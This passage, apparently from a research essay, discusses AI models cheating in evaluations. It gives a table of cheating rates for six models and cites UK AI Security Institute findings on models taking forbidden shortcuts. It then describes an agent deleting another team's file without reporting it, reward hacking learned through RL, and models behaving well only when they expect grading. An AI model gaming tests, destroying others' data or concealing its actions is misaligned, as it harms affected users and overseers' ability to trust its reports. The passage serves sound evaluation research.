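| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Rates like these depend heavily on the tasks and on what counts as cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute counted any action that broke a test's rules or went beyond its permitted scope. It used another language model to look for such actions and treats its results as lower bounds, since that model may have missed some. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests took forbidden shortcuts. When testers asked afterwards, the models called this behavior wrong less than half the time.

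A high rate of cheating doesn't establish that a model is reward-seeking. Some of the behavior Gray Swan counts has nothing to do with a scorer. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent could have done this through carelessness, or because it cared only about finishing the task.

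A model can also cheat out of habit. If marking difficult tests as "skip" earned rewards in training, the model may keep doing it without any idea of a grader. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* studied a model that learned to cheat through RL alone. It found a collection of tricks for particular situations and a slight preference for using them, but no broader change in character. This is evidence against assuming that cheating always reflects a general motive. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the opposite concern, that small-scale cheating is a warning about what a model will do when more is at stake. The gpt-oss-120b result gives this some support, because learning to cheat on tests made that model follow graders on unrelated matters of style.

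A low cheating rate doesn't rule out reward-seeking either. A model that expects its grader to punish cheating has reason to behave well in a test, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent rate could come from honesty or from correctly guessing what the testers wanted. Gray Swan could distinguish these explanations by running the same scenarios on two copies of a model, one that believes graders penalize cheating and one that believes they ignore it. An honest model should cheat equally rarely in both cases.
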